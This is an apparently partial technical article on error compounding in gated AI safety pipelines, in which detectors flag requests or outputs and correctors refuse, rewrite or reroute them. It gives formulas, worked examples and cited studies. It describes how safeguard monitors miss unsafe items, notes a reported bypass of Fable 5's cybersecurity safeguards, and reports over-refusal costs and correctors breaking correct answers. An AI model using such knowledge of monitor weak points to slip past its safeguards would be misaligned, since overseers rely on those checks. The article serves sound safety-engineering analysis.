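# Error compounding in gated pipelines of safety detectors and correctors

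## What a gated safety pipeline is

A gated safety pipeline screens an AI system's inputs or outputs in two steps. A detector, the gate, examines every user request or every system output and flags the ones that look unsafe. A corrector then acts on the flagged items, which it may block, rewrite, or hand to another model or a person. Everything else passes through unchanged. Such screening is common. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they screen live traffic, and that openly available guard models follow the same pattern.

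A great deal can rest on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, because strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards surround it, while organisations must apply for Mythos. If Fable's safeguards fail, the public has something close to the restricted model. Good marks for each part of a pipeline do not settle whether the whole will fail. The best corrector does nothing for an unsafe item that the gate let pass, and an alert gate in front of a clumsy corrector spoils good answers. (An unsafe item, here and below, is a request or output that calls for correction. Every other item is safe.)

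### The path of one item

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 a writer typed "What is protein?" into Claude Fable 5, and the system switched to a weaker model. The switch was a mistake because the question was harmless, but the system would have handled a question that warranted the switch in the same way.

The gate first scores how closely an item resembles unsafe material. If the score is above a threshold that the designers set beforehand, the gate flags the item and triggers the corrector; otherwise the item passes. For Fable 5, correction means running the same request again on one of Anthropic's Opus models and showing the user a notice of the change, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* explains. The checks cover everything the model reads, including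 files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can raise a flag. If nothing is flagged, Fable answers and the corrector does not run.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring in more detail, for a system that Anthropic built against jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round a model's safeguards). A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, scores the reply again as each new word or word fragment appears. A running average smooths the scores so that one odd word cannot trigger further checks. When the smoothed score crosses a threshold, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores into a verdict. Sending an item to a slower and usually better stage, instead of deciding at once, is called escalation. In a month-long trial, the probe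 escalated about 5.5% of live traffic and the system marked 0.05% for refusal, which means that the system judged more than 99% of the escalated items acceptable.

The gate in *MemMend* (2026), a system that corrects answers drawn from stored memory, is much cruder and uses fixed rules instead of a learned score. It flags an answer if the answer is noncommittal or longer than 20 words, or if the question asks for a list, but it always passes a plain "No".

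### Four kinds of corrector

The simplest corrector is a refusal. For example, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block outright any request that their classifiers flag as an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5*.

A rewrite keeps the item and changes part of it. The editor in *MemMend* replaces one to three passages of a flagged answer and must cite the stored source that supports the change. It corrects factual answers rather than dangerous ones, but a safety rewriter would also have to choose what to change and what to keep.

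A fallback model answers in place of the original. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5. Opus 5 knows enough to help with most questions but, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), cannot give a malicious user as much assistance as Fable 5 could.

The last kind is a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature in which automated monitoring flags conversations that suggest a serious risk of self-harm. A small trained team then decides whether to notify a friend or relative the user has nominated. OpenAI tries to complete each review in under an hour.

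### The basic rates

Suppose 1,000 items reach a pipeline, and 40 of them are unsafe. The figures in this table are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Items | Flagged by the gate | Passed untouched | Flagged items after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40 | 36 | 4 | 27 made safe, 9 still unsafe |
| Safe | 960 | 48 | 912 | 36 still good, 12 broken |
| All | 1,000 | 84 | 916 | |

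Six rates describe what happened, and each has its own denominator.

- Prevalence (π) is the share of all items that are unsafe before the pipeline acts: 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
- Recall (r) is the share of unsafe items that the gate flags: 36 of 40, or 90%. The other four are misses, or false negatives.
- The false alarm rate (f) is the share of safe items that the gate flags: 48 of 960, or 5%. These 48 are false positives.
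- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe: 36 of 84, or about 43%.
- The repair rate (s) is the share of flagged unsafe items that the corrector makes safe: 27 of 36, or 75%.
- The break rate (b) is the share of flagged safe items that the corrector makes wrong, unsafe or useless: 12 of 48, or 25%.

The residual error is the share of items that are still unsafe or have been broken when they leave the pipeline. It depends on both the gate and the corrector.

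This gate flags 90% of unsafe items and only 5% of safe ones, but most of the items it flags are safe because safe items are far more numerous. Precision, the share of flagged items that are actually unsafe, falls further as unsafe items become rarer. With 4 unsafe items per 1,000 instead of 40, and the same recall and false alarm rate, it drops to about 7%. A corrector behind such a gate works almost entirely on items that need no correction.

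Recall and the false alarm rate tend to rise and fall together, since a gate that flags more readily catches more harmful and more harmless content. Only a better detector, rather than a stricter or laxer one, improves both rates at once. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a model that screens chatbot replies, reports that relabelling 19,033 borderline training examples as safe halved the false alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the model had begun to treat whole topics as harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a change in the opposite direction. After researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

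The repair and break rates describe the corrector. When the corrector is a refusal, both rates are close to 100%, because it stops nearly every flagged unsafe item and gives no useful answer to any flagged safe request. For correctors that rewrite, the two rates need to be measured separately. *GGC* (2026), a system that checks and rewrites database queries, reports accuracy separately for queries that began wrong and queries that began right. In its better configuration, about 88% of the queries that began wrong came out correct, and nearly all the queries that began right stayed right. The 88% depends on both the gate and the corrector, because a wrong query that the gate passes stays wrong.

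### Why designers gate at all

The most obvious reason to use a gate is cost, even though sending everything to the corrector would seem safer. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on websites, estimates that one fast detector costs about $93,000 a year to screen ten million requests a day. If a slower, more careful examination costs $0.003 per request, examining every request would cost about $11 million a year, and examining one in a hundred would cost about $110,000.

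Language-model safeguards run into the same problem. Anthropic's first generation of jailbreak classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but *Exstill* reports that they also required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues say that these two drawbacks limited how widely Anthropic could deploy the system. Their own design combines a lightweight first check with more efficient detectors, and uses about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange.

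*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives a similar account. OpenAI's internal model, Safety Reasoner, reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. Running it on everything would take too much time and computing power, so OpenAI uses small, fast, high-recall classifiers to select what it reviews in areas such as biology and self-harm. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computation in some launches. Because users are waiting for a reply, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background and intervenes afterwards if it finds something unsafe.

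The other reason for a gate is that correctors damage safe items. If all 1,000 items in the table went to the same corrector, it would repair 30 unsafe items instead of 27 at a repair rate of 75%, but it would damage 240 safe items instead of 12 at a break rate of 25%. Real correctors may behave differently on ordinary traffic than on flagged items, but the break rate would have to be far lower for three extra repairs to be worth the damage.

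*Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) shows the damage in practice. The system attempts repairs only on mathematical solutions that look suspicious. When allowed to generate two candidate repairs, it fixed more wrong answers but also began replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Loosening one of the checks on candidates led it to accept more repairs and lowered final accuracy. To address this, the designers had the system accept a repair only when it looked safer than keeping the original, but this also rejected some good repairs.

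### Why a miss and a false alarm are unequal

If the gate misses an item, the corrector never receives it, so improving the corrector can't help, and the miss is final unless another layer can catch it. *WebOverlay* (2026), a study of software that finds pop-ups covering web pages, tested a lightweight detector placed in front of the main model to save computation. Halving the main model's workload this way caused roughly a third of the real pop-ups to be lost at the gate, with no way to recover them. The study concluded that the main model should examine every page when missed pop-ups matter, and that a gate is worthwhile only if it needs very little computation and is also good at ranking items by suspicion.

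Safety systems often have other layers. Anthropic trains Fable 5 itself to decline dangerous requests and reviews past use for patterns of abuse. This review can lead to action against an offender, but it happens too late to withhold an answer the user has already read.

False alarms, by contrast, do reach the corrector, which can undo them if it has the option of leaving a good item alone. The editor in *MemMend* can return KEEP instead of EDIT, and the reviewers behind OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature can decide that no notification is warranted. When the system simply refuses, a wrongly flagged item gets no second check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from about 93% to 56% once refusals counted as failures.

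A fallback model does less damage than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, though it may be a worse one. The same article reports that, on a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those its safeguards diverted to the weaker Opus 4.8. The gap suggests that the fallback lowers quality, but it is only a rough guide to how much, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

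This inequality pushes designers towards gates that flag too much. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. By August 2026, a rewritten and retrained biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company also checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful content. This check was necessary because a more lenient gate would also reduce fallbacks.

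### Two older problems

Engineers faced both parts of this problem well before language models. A cascade is a chain of detectors in which each one sees only what the previous one passed on. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) built one to find faces in images fast enough for video. A face detector has to examine many small windows within each picture, and almost none of them contain a face. One of their test sets had 507 faces among 75 million windows. Their cascade starts with a detector that needs only about 60 processor instructions, and uses more complex ones only on the few windows that remain. Any detector can permanently reject a window, so Viola and Jones considered the early filter's false negative rate the most important measure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces today's layered monitoring of language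 models back to this work.

A reject option lets a classifier give no answer and pass the case on, at a set penalty. The idea comes from machines that read printed characters, where misreading a smudged letter may do more harm than asking a clerk to look at it. C. K. Chow took up the problem in 1957, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described how errors fall as a machine rejects more cases. The lecture slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* describe sending rejected cases to another system or a human supervisor, much as a safety pipeline sends flagged items to a fallback model or a reviewer. But a classifier with a reject option passes on the cases where its confidence is low, whereas a safety gate usually passes on the ones it scores as unsafe. Neither catches an unsafe item that it confidently scores as safe.

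## Calculating the error that leaves the pipeline

The prevalence and the four rates that describe the gate and the corrector are enough to calculate the residual error. The formula adds up the errors that remain after each kind of item passes through the pipeline.

### The formula

In this example, the pipeline receives 100,000 items, of which 1% are unsafe. The gate has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The corrector repairs 95% of the unsafe items it receives and breaks 5% of the safe ones. The items split into four branches, based on whether they are unsafe and whether the gate flags them.

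| Branch | Share of all items | Items | Errors on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, missed | π(1 − r) | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe, flagged | π·r | 900 | 45 |
| Safe, flagged | (1 − π)·f | 1,980 | 99 |
| Safe, passed | (1 − π)(1 − f) | 97,020 | 0 |

Every missed unsafe item is an error. Of the flagged unsafe items, the share 1 − s stays unsafe, which adds π·r(1 − s). Together these two terms come to π(1 − r·s), because r·s is the share of unsafe items that the gate flags and the corrector also repairs. Flagged safe items add (1 − π)·f·b, so:

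residual error = π(1 − r·s) + (1 − π)·f·b

In the example, 145 unsafe items remain and the corrector has broken 99 good ones, for a total of 244 errors, compared with 1,000 without the pipeline. The gate catches 90% of unsafe items and the corrector fixes 95% of those, so together they make only 85.5% of unsafe items safe.

The formula is exact as long as s and b describe the items that this particular gate flags, even if the gate and the corrector do not fail independently. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, sets out the same accounting for a language model that revises an earlier answer, and calls it an identity rather than an empirical model. The formula becomes a forecast, which can be wrong, when someone takes the repair rate from a separate test of the corrector or applies old rates to new traffic.

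Reitich tried such forecasts on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels. Rates pooled over all the problems predicted the outcome well for a new sample of the same kind, but could fail when the mix of easy and hard problems changed. Using separate rates for each level reduced the average error. A safety team can do the same by applying the formula to each category of request and adding the results.

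### When the pipeline makes things worse

Now suppose that only 100 of the 100,000 items (0.1%) are unsafe, and that all four rates stay the same. The gate flags 90 of the unsafe items and the corrector repairs 85.5 of those on average, which leaves 14.5 unsafe. The gate also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 safe items, and the corrector breaks about 100 of those. In total, about 114 errors leave the pipeline, compared with 100 if nothing had been done.

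The pipeline breaks even when it repairs as many items as it breaks, that is, when π·r·s = (1 − π)·f·b. Solving for the prevalence gives:

break-even prevalence = f·b / (f·b + r·s)

With the rates above, this is 0.001 / 0.856, or about 0.12%. If unsafe items are rarer than roughly one in 856, the pipeline adds more errors than it removes.

The choice of corrector can change the break-even prevalence a lot. If the same gate triggers a refusal, for which s and b are both about 100%, the break-even prevalence rises to 2.2%. A pipeline that refuses therefore needs a far lower false alarm rate than one that rewrites. Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers marked 0.05% of live traffic for refusal, so their false alarm rate can't have been much above 0.05%, even if every refusal was a mistake.

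*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026), a study of models that revise their own answers, expresses the same condition as a minimum ratio of the gate's recall to its false-alarm rate. In the notation used here, the pipeline helps if r/f is greater than (1 − π)·b / (π·s). The example gate has a ratio of 45, which is above the roughly 5 required at a prevalence of 1% but below the roughly 53 required at 0.1%.

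Without a gate, every item goes to the corrector and r/f is 1. Reitich works out the case where 95% of answers are already right. There are then 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a corrector that breaks more than one right answer in 19 does net harm even if it repairs every wrong one.

The calculations so far count an escaped unsafe item and a spoiled good one as equally bad, which they rarely are. A user who gets a poor answer about cell biology can ask again, but a usable protocol for growing a pathogen can't be withdrawn once it has escaped. If one escaped item is as bad as w spoiled ones, the quantity to minimise is w·π(1 − r·s) + (1 − π)·f·b, and the break-even prevalence becomes f·b / (f·b + w·r·s). At 0.1% prevalence, the example pipeline is worth having once w exceeds about 1.2. With w at 100, it is worth having even if only one item in 85,000 is unsafe.

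The weight has to come from a judgment about harm because it can't be calculated from the test results. It may also have to vary within one pipeline. When a corrector breaks a harmless answer by making it dangerous, that break should carry the same weight as an escaped item. A weight of 100 chosen for malware may be far too high for mild profanity.

### Finding the weakest stage

Changing one rate at a time and recalculating shows where an improvement would help most. The table below shows the results of halving the rate of each kind of failure in turn, again for 100,000 items.

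| Change | Unsafe items left (π = 1%) | Good items broken (π = 1%) | All errors (π = 1%) | All errors (π = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 99 | 244 | 114.4 |
| Recall from 90% to 95% | 97.5 | 99 | 196.5 | 109.7 |
| Repair rate from 95% to 97.5% | 122.5 | 99 | 221.5 | 112.2 |
| False alarm rate from 2% to 1% | 145 | 49.5 | 194.5 | 64.5 |
| Break rate from 5% to 2.5% | 145 | 49.5 | 194.5 | 64.5 |

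If all errors count equally, halving the misses, the false alarms or the breaks at 1% prevalence reduces the total by about the same amount. At 0.1% prevalence, improving recall barely reduces it. Weighting the errors by severity can change which improvement helps most. If an escaped item is ten times as bad as a spoiled one, halving the misses at 1% prevalence does as much good as preventing 475 spoiled items, while halving the false alarms does only as much as preventing about 50.

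Recall and the repair rate multiply each other, so raising the lower of the two by a percentage point removes more errors than raising the higher one by the same amount. Each also limits what improving the other can achieve. With recall at 90%, even a perfect corrector leaves 100 of the 1,000 unsafe items, and with a repair rate of 95%, even a perfect gate leaves 50. Starting from those rates, raising the repair rate to 99% removes at most 36 more errors, while raising recall to 94% removes up to 38.

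Changing the gate's threshold changes several of the rates at once, although the table treats them as if each could be changed separately. It also changes which cases reach the corrector, a problem that later sections discuss.

The calculation also needs outcomes for the same items before and after correction, because final accuracy may not show how many answers the corrector fixed and how many it broke. Reitich revisits a published result in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school maths problems right, but only 183 after reviewing its own answers. The review could have fixed none of the nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken 17, and the published totals fit both cases. The two cases would call for quite different remedies.

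In Reitich's own experiment, one model received 500 arithmetic problems along with another model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 received solutions from Mistral, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and made 114 of its 419 right answers wrong. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and made 10 of its 173 right answers wrong. Repair and break rates thus depend on the combination of models, instructions and tasks, and a designer who changes any one of these has to measure both rates again.

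### A measured case from chemistry

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* and compare it with a working system. They study factual errors rather than unsafe content, which is an advantage because a database can show whether an answer is right.

Polat and colleagues asked four language models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B) 528 questions about compounds and crystals, ranging from famous substances to recent drugs. In the gated version, a program extracts checkable claims from the model's answer, such as a molecular formula, and looks them up in reference databases. If a claim disagrees with the record, the program gives the model the reference value and has it answer again. The lookup is the gate, and the model, once given the reference value, is the corrector. For comparison, they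 also ran the models with no check, with a request to criticise their own answers, with reference data supplied for every question, and with a choice among eight sampled answers.

For molecular formulas, the gated version cut the error rate from 22% to 4%, using less than a third of the lookups needed to check every question. Nearly all of the gain came from the two open-weight models. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek v4 Pro's fell from 20% to 2%, while GPT-5.5's was only 1% before gating.

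These percentages cover only answers from which the program could read a formula. If unreadable answers also count as failures, 25% of the gated answers still failed. Some of those contained the right formula in a form that the program couldn't parse, so the failure rate for a human reader would probably have been lower. But a pipeline that passes its output to other software would have failed 25% of the time.

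Detection was the weak stage. Across the kinds of claim, the gate's recall ranged from 19% to 94%, whereas the corrector repaired 80–97% of the errors that reached it. On formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), Qwen3-235B was wrong 59% of the time, but the gate caught none of the 57 errors counted in the live runs, and accuracy did not improve. An additional model, Claude Haiku 4.5, got half its formulas wrong, and the pipeline did not lower that rate because the extraction program could not read the subscript characters in them. A better corrector would not have helped with these errors.

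#### Predicted and observed error

For molecular formulas, the gate's recall was 82% and the repair rate was 97%. Polat and colleagues treat breaks as negligible and put these values into the formula, which gives 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%. They observed about 4%.

The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because two errors in the prediction partly cancel. Among the 444 answers graded both with and without the gate, 86 changed from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong. If 22% of the 444 were wrong at first, or about 98, then 12 stayed wrong and the 6 newly wrong answers brought the total to 18, or 4%. The prediction left out answers that change from right to wrong, which make up a third of that remaining error. But it also underestimated the share of wrong answers that the system would fix, giving 0.82 × 0.97, or 80%, when the system fixed 86 of 98, or 88%.

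The surplus probably arose because the gated runs started from freshly generated answers, some of which differed from the originals before any correction. The formula assumes that answers the gate passes don't change. The discrepancy is larger on formation energy, where 45 of about 115 wrong answers became right, though the gate caught only 19% of errors, or about 22. Roughly half of those improvements can't have come from the corrector, and some of the 18 answers that got worse may also be chance variation. Saving the exact answer that enters the gate, and grading that same answer again when it leaves, would remove this ambiguity.

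#### Recall on the bench and in the loop

The choice of recall figure matters more than the small gap between prediction and result. Polat and colleagues' checker caught 92% of wrong formulas in a fixed set of saved answers, but 82% in live operation. For formation energy, the figures were 31% and 19%. Recall was lower in live operation, where the model has to repeat the wrong claim in a form that the program can extract and connect to the right substance, and sometimes the model phrases the answer differently.

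With the bench figure of 92%, the equation predicts a residual error of 2.4% for molecular formulas, slightly more than half the error the system actually left. Polat and colleagues use the live figure throughout and treat the bench figure as an upper limit.

#### More recall without more accuracy

A second detector was added to catch more formation-energy errors. It sent each model the same question several times and flagged the answer if the samples disagreed. It ran only when the database check had found nothing. Recall in the loop rose from 19% to about 94%, but the final error rate stayed flat or got slightly worse.

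The formula accounts for both reasons. Formation-energy values vary between samples whether or not the original answer is right, so the new detector flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers, including 94% of the correct ones. When recall equals the false-alarm rate, the detector doesn't separate wrong answers from correct ones, and the pipeline behaves as though it had no gate. The repair rate also fell, because disagreement among samples indicates that the model is unsure but doesn't supply the correct value. Only 46% of the flagged answers that the model regenerated were correct.

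Asking the models to criticise their own work without a database made the results slightly worse. On formation energy, it made 55 correct answers wrong and fixed 35 wrong ones, raising the error rate from 31% to 38%. A longer procedure, in which the model wrote and answered its own verification questions before revising, did not help either.

#### Near the ceiling

A test on physical constants came close to the situation below break-even. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all 35 constants right unaided, so π was zero and the pipeline could only add errors. With the pipeline, their scores fell to 97% and 94%, drops of one and two constants that are too small to be statistically significant. Each loss began with a false alarm on a correct answer. The losses disappeared in a later run, mainly because Polat and colleagues had replaced an outdated reference value, which lowered the false alarm rate.

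Faulty references can also distort the measured prevalence of errors. For the band gap, an electronic property of materials, the checker flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values that differed from a calculated value in the database. When Polat and colleagues accepted either kind of value, the measured error rate fell from 35% to zero. Anyone who had put 35% into the formula would have concluded that the pipeline had many errors to correct.

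A lower error rate in the checked claims also doesn't guarantee a better final answer. In 52 further tasks, the model had to use a fact, such as a formula, to work out another value, such as a molar mass. Checking only the facts left final accuracy at 80%, compared with 83% without the pipeline, a difference that could be due to chance. The gate flagged claims often, but 203 of the 205 flags that the researchers audited concerned claims that didn't affect the answer, and the pipeline didn't check the arithmetic that did. When the researchers added a check on the calculated result, accuracy rose to 90%. Designers of a safety pipeline therefore need to decide at the outset what counts as an item. If users act on the whole reply, the rates in the formula should be rates for whole replies.

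### When repair is the weak stage

Detection limited the chemistry system largely because its corrector had the right answer to copy. Many correctors have no such answer. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied models that either reviewed their own answers to maths and science questions or revised them after seeing other models' answers. When the models changed an answer, most of the new answers were wrong in all 14 comparisons (53% to 94%). The models seldom changed an answer that had been right, so the repair rate was roughly 6–47%.

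Nilayam and colleagues count an error as detected only if the model changes its answer, so an error counts as missed if the model registers a possible mistake but keeps its answer. Their figures still show that a stricter gate in such a system would send more errors to a corrector that usually replaces one wrong answer with another.

A model's ability to detect its errors is a poor predictor of its ability to correct them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, among older models, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The Claude model could correct more errors than it detected because it could revise answers it had not identified as wrong. If a gate had let it revise only the answers it flagged, it could have corrected at most 10.1% of its errors.

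Scoring errors can also look like repairs. Chen and colleagues studied models of several sizes that revised their answers to test questions, and separated real changes of answer from cases where the scoring program had failed to read one of the two versions. Where unreadable first answers were common, these reading failures had a larger effect than real changes. In a small trial with two very large models, revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 percentage points, but the readable answers showed no net improvement. Polat and colleagues had the same problem with their physical constants. Their first analysis showed accuracy rising from 84% to 99%, but a line-by-line audit found that most of the "errors" were correct values in a notation that the program had misread. Their result for molecular formulas stands, because they checked that unreadable answers were equally common with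 and without correction and audited the flagged errors by hand.

### Checking again after correction

A pipeline can inspect its corrector's work by running a detector over the output. Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI‐augmented security pipelines*, analyse this design for software security. A detector flags code that looks vulnerable to attack, a repair tool rewrites it, and the same detector examines the result. What they call the fix rate is the repair rate s, and they show that:

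true fix rate = fix rate × recall

Suppose 1,000 pieces of code are vulnerable, the detector's recall is 90%, and the tool's fix rate is 50%. The detector flags 900 and the tool repairs 450 of them. The true fix rate is 45%, because the 100 pieces the detector missed never reached the tool.

The second check examines the 450 failed repairs. At the same recall, it catches 405 and passes 45 as sound. Together with the 100 that the first check missed, the pipeline treats 145 vulnerable pieces as safe. (The match with the 145 in the earlier example is a coincidence.) In general, the total number of misses is the first check's misses multiplied by 1 + (1 − fix rate) × recall, which is 1.45 here.

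The growth is relative to what the detector missed the first time. The second check does not make any code worse, and without it all 450 failed repairs would go out along with the 100 misses. However, its verdicts overstate the fix rate. It approves 495 of the 900 pieces that went for repair, of which 450 are real repairs and 45 are failures. An operator who relies on these verdicts, and leaves false alarms aside, would see a fix rate of 55%. The repair tool actually fixes 50% of the vulnerable code it receives, and the pipeline fixes 45% of all vulnerable code.

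In Mezzi and colleagues' formula, better recall raises the growth factor but lowers the number of misses, although they conclude that the number rises. With a fix rate of 50%, misses per 1,000 vulnerable pieces fall from 625 at 50% recall to 145 at 90% recall.

#### A pipeline whose parts had separate tests

Mezzi and colleagues apply the calculation to AIBugHunter, a tool that combines an existing detector with an existing repair model. Its developers had tested the two parts separately but not together. At 86% recall, the detector would flag 756 of 879 vulnerable code samples, and at 44% accuracy, the repair model would fix 333 of those. Mezzi and colleagues report 423 uncorrected samples, but that figure includes only flagged samples. Adding the 123 that the detector would miss raises the total to 546, which means the tool would fix 38% of the vulnerable samples.

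The recall figure is uncertain. Mezzi and colleagues collected 2,227 recall values for vulnerability detectors from 116 publications and found a range from 6% to 100%, with a mean of 75%. When they simulated the pipeline with this range, the true fix rate ranged from 3% to 47%, though by the formula it can't exceed the repair model's own rate of 44%. The recall range combines many detectors and data sets, so its lower end shows how low recall could be on unfamiliar code more than it predicts how this tool will perform. Even so, reporting only 44% for the pipeline would give its best case.

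#### What the second check does to safe items

The gain from a second check depends on what happens to the items it catches. In the example with 100,000 items and 1% prevalence, the corrector fails on 45 unsafe items. If a second check catches 90% of these and the system refuses them, the number of unsafe items that leave the pipeline falls from 145 to 104.5.

But the second check also runs on the 1,881 safe items that the gate flagged by mistake and the corrector left intact. If it flags 2% of them, the system refuses another 38 safe items, and total errors fall only from 244 to about 241. That may be a good trade, since it replaces escapes with refusals.

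A false alarm rate of 2% is optimistic for these items because the same detector has already flagged every one of them. If the corrector returns them more or less unchanged, the detector will probably flag most of them again. If it flagged them all, the pipeline would refuse 1,881 good items and end with more errors than with no safeguards. The recall of the second check is just as doubtful. A detector will readily catch a failed repair that left the code unchanged, but it may miss one that removed the signs of the flaw but not the flaw itself. Mezzi and colleagues assume that the detector works equally well on code before and after repair, and plan to use two different detectors in future. A later section examines whether two stages tend to fail on the same items.

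#### Does the corrector break nothing?

Their model also assumes that the repair tool never damages sound code that the detector flagged by mistake, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption sets b to zero and removes the second half of the residual-error formula.

The number of errors that remain depends on the break rate. In the earlier example of 100,000 items at 1% prevalence, recall is 90%, the fix rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is 2%. The pipeline repairs 450 items and sends 1,980 safe ones to the corrector. If the corrector breaks none of the safe items, 550 of the original 1,000 errors remain. If it breaks 5% of them, the total is 649. Above a break rate of about 23%, the corrector breaks more items than it repairs, and the pipeline leaves more errors than it started with.

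Some correctors do break that many. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) measured how often a language model introduces errors when correcting speech transcripts. The model broke between 12.8% and 31.9% of its own error-free drafts when it had only the text, depending on the collection of recordings, and between 1.0% and 2.6% when it also had the audio. The exact values are uncertain because some of these rates are based on few error-free drafts and spelling changes count as breaks. In the example above, 12.8% would mean 253 broken items and 31.9% would mean 632. The recording serves much the same purpose here as the reference value did in the chemistry system.

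*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result. In the study, a small detector read a model's internal activations and flagged arithmetic steps that looked wrong, and the model was then prompted to redo them. The detector flagged 22 correct steps by mistake, and the model left all 22 intact under most of the prompts, so a break rate of zero is at least plausible for some correctors. But with a sample this small, a corrector that broke 10% of such steps would still leave all 22 intact about one time in ten. The model also corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 wrong steps that the detector flagged, so it may have preserved the correct steps only because it rarely changed anything.

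## Chains of detectors: what multiplies and what it costs

The residual-error formula treats the gate as a single detector with one recall and one false alarm rate. Many deployed gates contain several detectors, and the gate's overall rates depend on how designers connect the detectors.

### Two ways to connect detectors

An escalation chain is a cascade in which the corrector acts on an item only if every detector flags it. In parallel layers, every detector examines every item, and the corrector acts if any one of them flags it. Anthropic's first jailbreak classifiers formed parallel layers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's reply, so an attacker had to get past both.

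If the detectors make their mistakes independently of one another, the rates for a gate with k detectors are:

- Escalation chain: recall = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ, and false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ
- Parallel layers: recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₖ), and false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₖ)

Each detector added to a chain makes the chain miss some more unsafe items, but it removes a far larger share of the false alarms. In parallel layers, the miss rates multiply, so misses fall quickly, while small false alarm rates roughly add.

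The table applies these formulas to copies of the earlier example gate, which has 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate. As before, there are 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are unsafe.

| Arrangement | Recall | False alarm rate | Unsafe items missed | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 2% | 100 | 1,980 |
| Two in a chain | 81% | 0.04% | 190 | 40 |
| Three in a chain | 72.9% | 0.0008% | 271 | 1 |
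| Two in parallel | 99% | 3.96% | 10 | 3,920 |
| Three in parallel | 99.9% | 5.88% | 1 | 5,822 |

Which arrangement is better depends on the corrector. If the corrector is a refusal, every false alarm spoils a good item, so two detectors in a chain leave 230 errors and two in parallel leave 3,930. The chain is better unless one escaped item counts for more than about 22 spoiled ones. With the earlier rewriting corrector, which repairs 95% of unsafe items and breaks 5% of safe ones, the chain leaves about 232 errors and the parallel layers about 256. But about 230 of the chain's errors are escaped unsafe items, compared with about 60 for the parallel layers, so the parallel layers are better if an escaped item counts even modestly more than a broken safe one.

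Multiplying the rates along a chain is exact if each rate after the first describes only the items that reach that stage. Using rates from separate tests instead requires assuming that the detectors are independent, which is usually too optimistic. Safe items that trigger the first detector tend to look unsafe, so the second is more likely to flag them too. If the second detector flagged 20% of the 1,980 false alarms it received, instead of 2%, 396 would remain rather than 40. A later section explains how to check whether detectors flag the same safe items.

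Parallel layers all run on nearly every item, so the compute they use adds up. In a chain, each later stage runs only on items the previous stage flagged, so the average compute per item is c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …, where cᵢ is the compute stage i uses per item it checks and pᵢ is the share of those items it flags. If the first stage uses little compute and flags few items, later stages can use much more.

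### The Viola–Jones cascade

The face detector that Viola and Jones published in 2001 shows how to build such a chain. Image windows that contain a face correspond to unsafe items, and all other windows correspond to safe ones.

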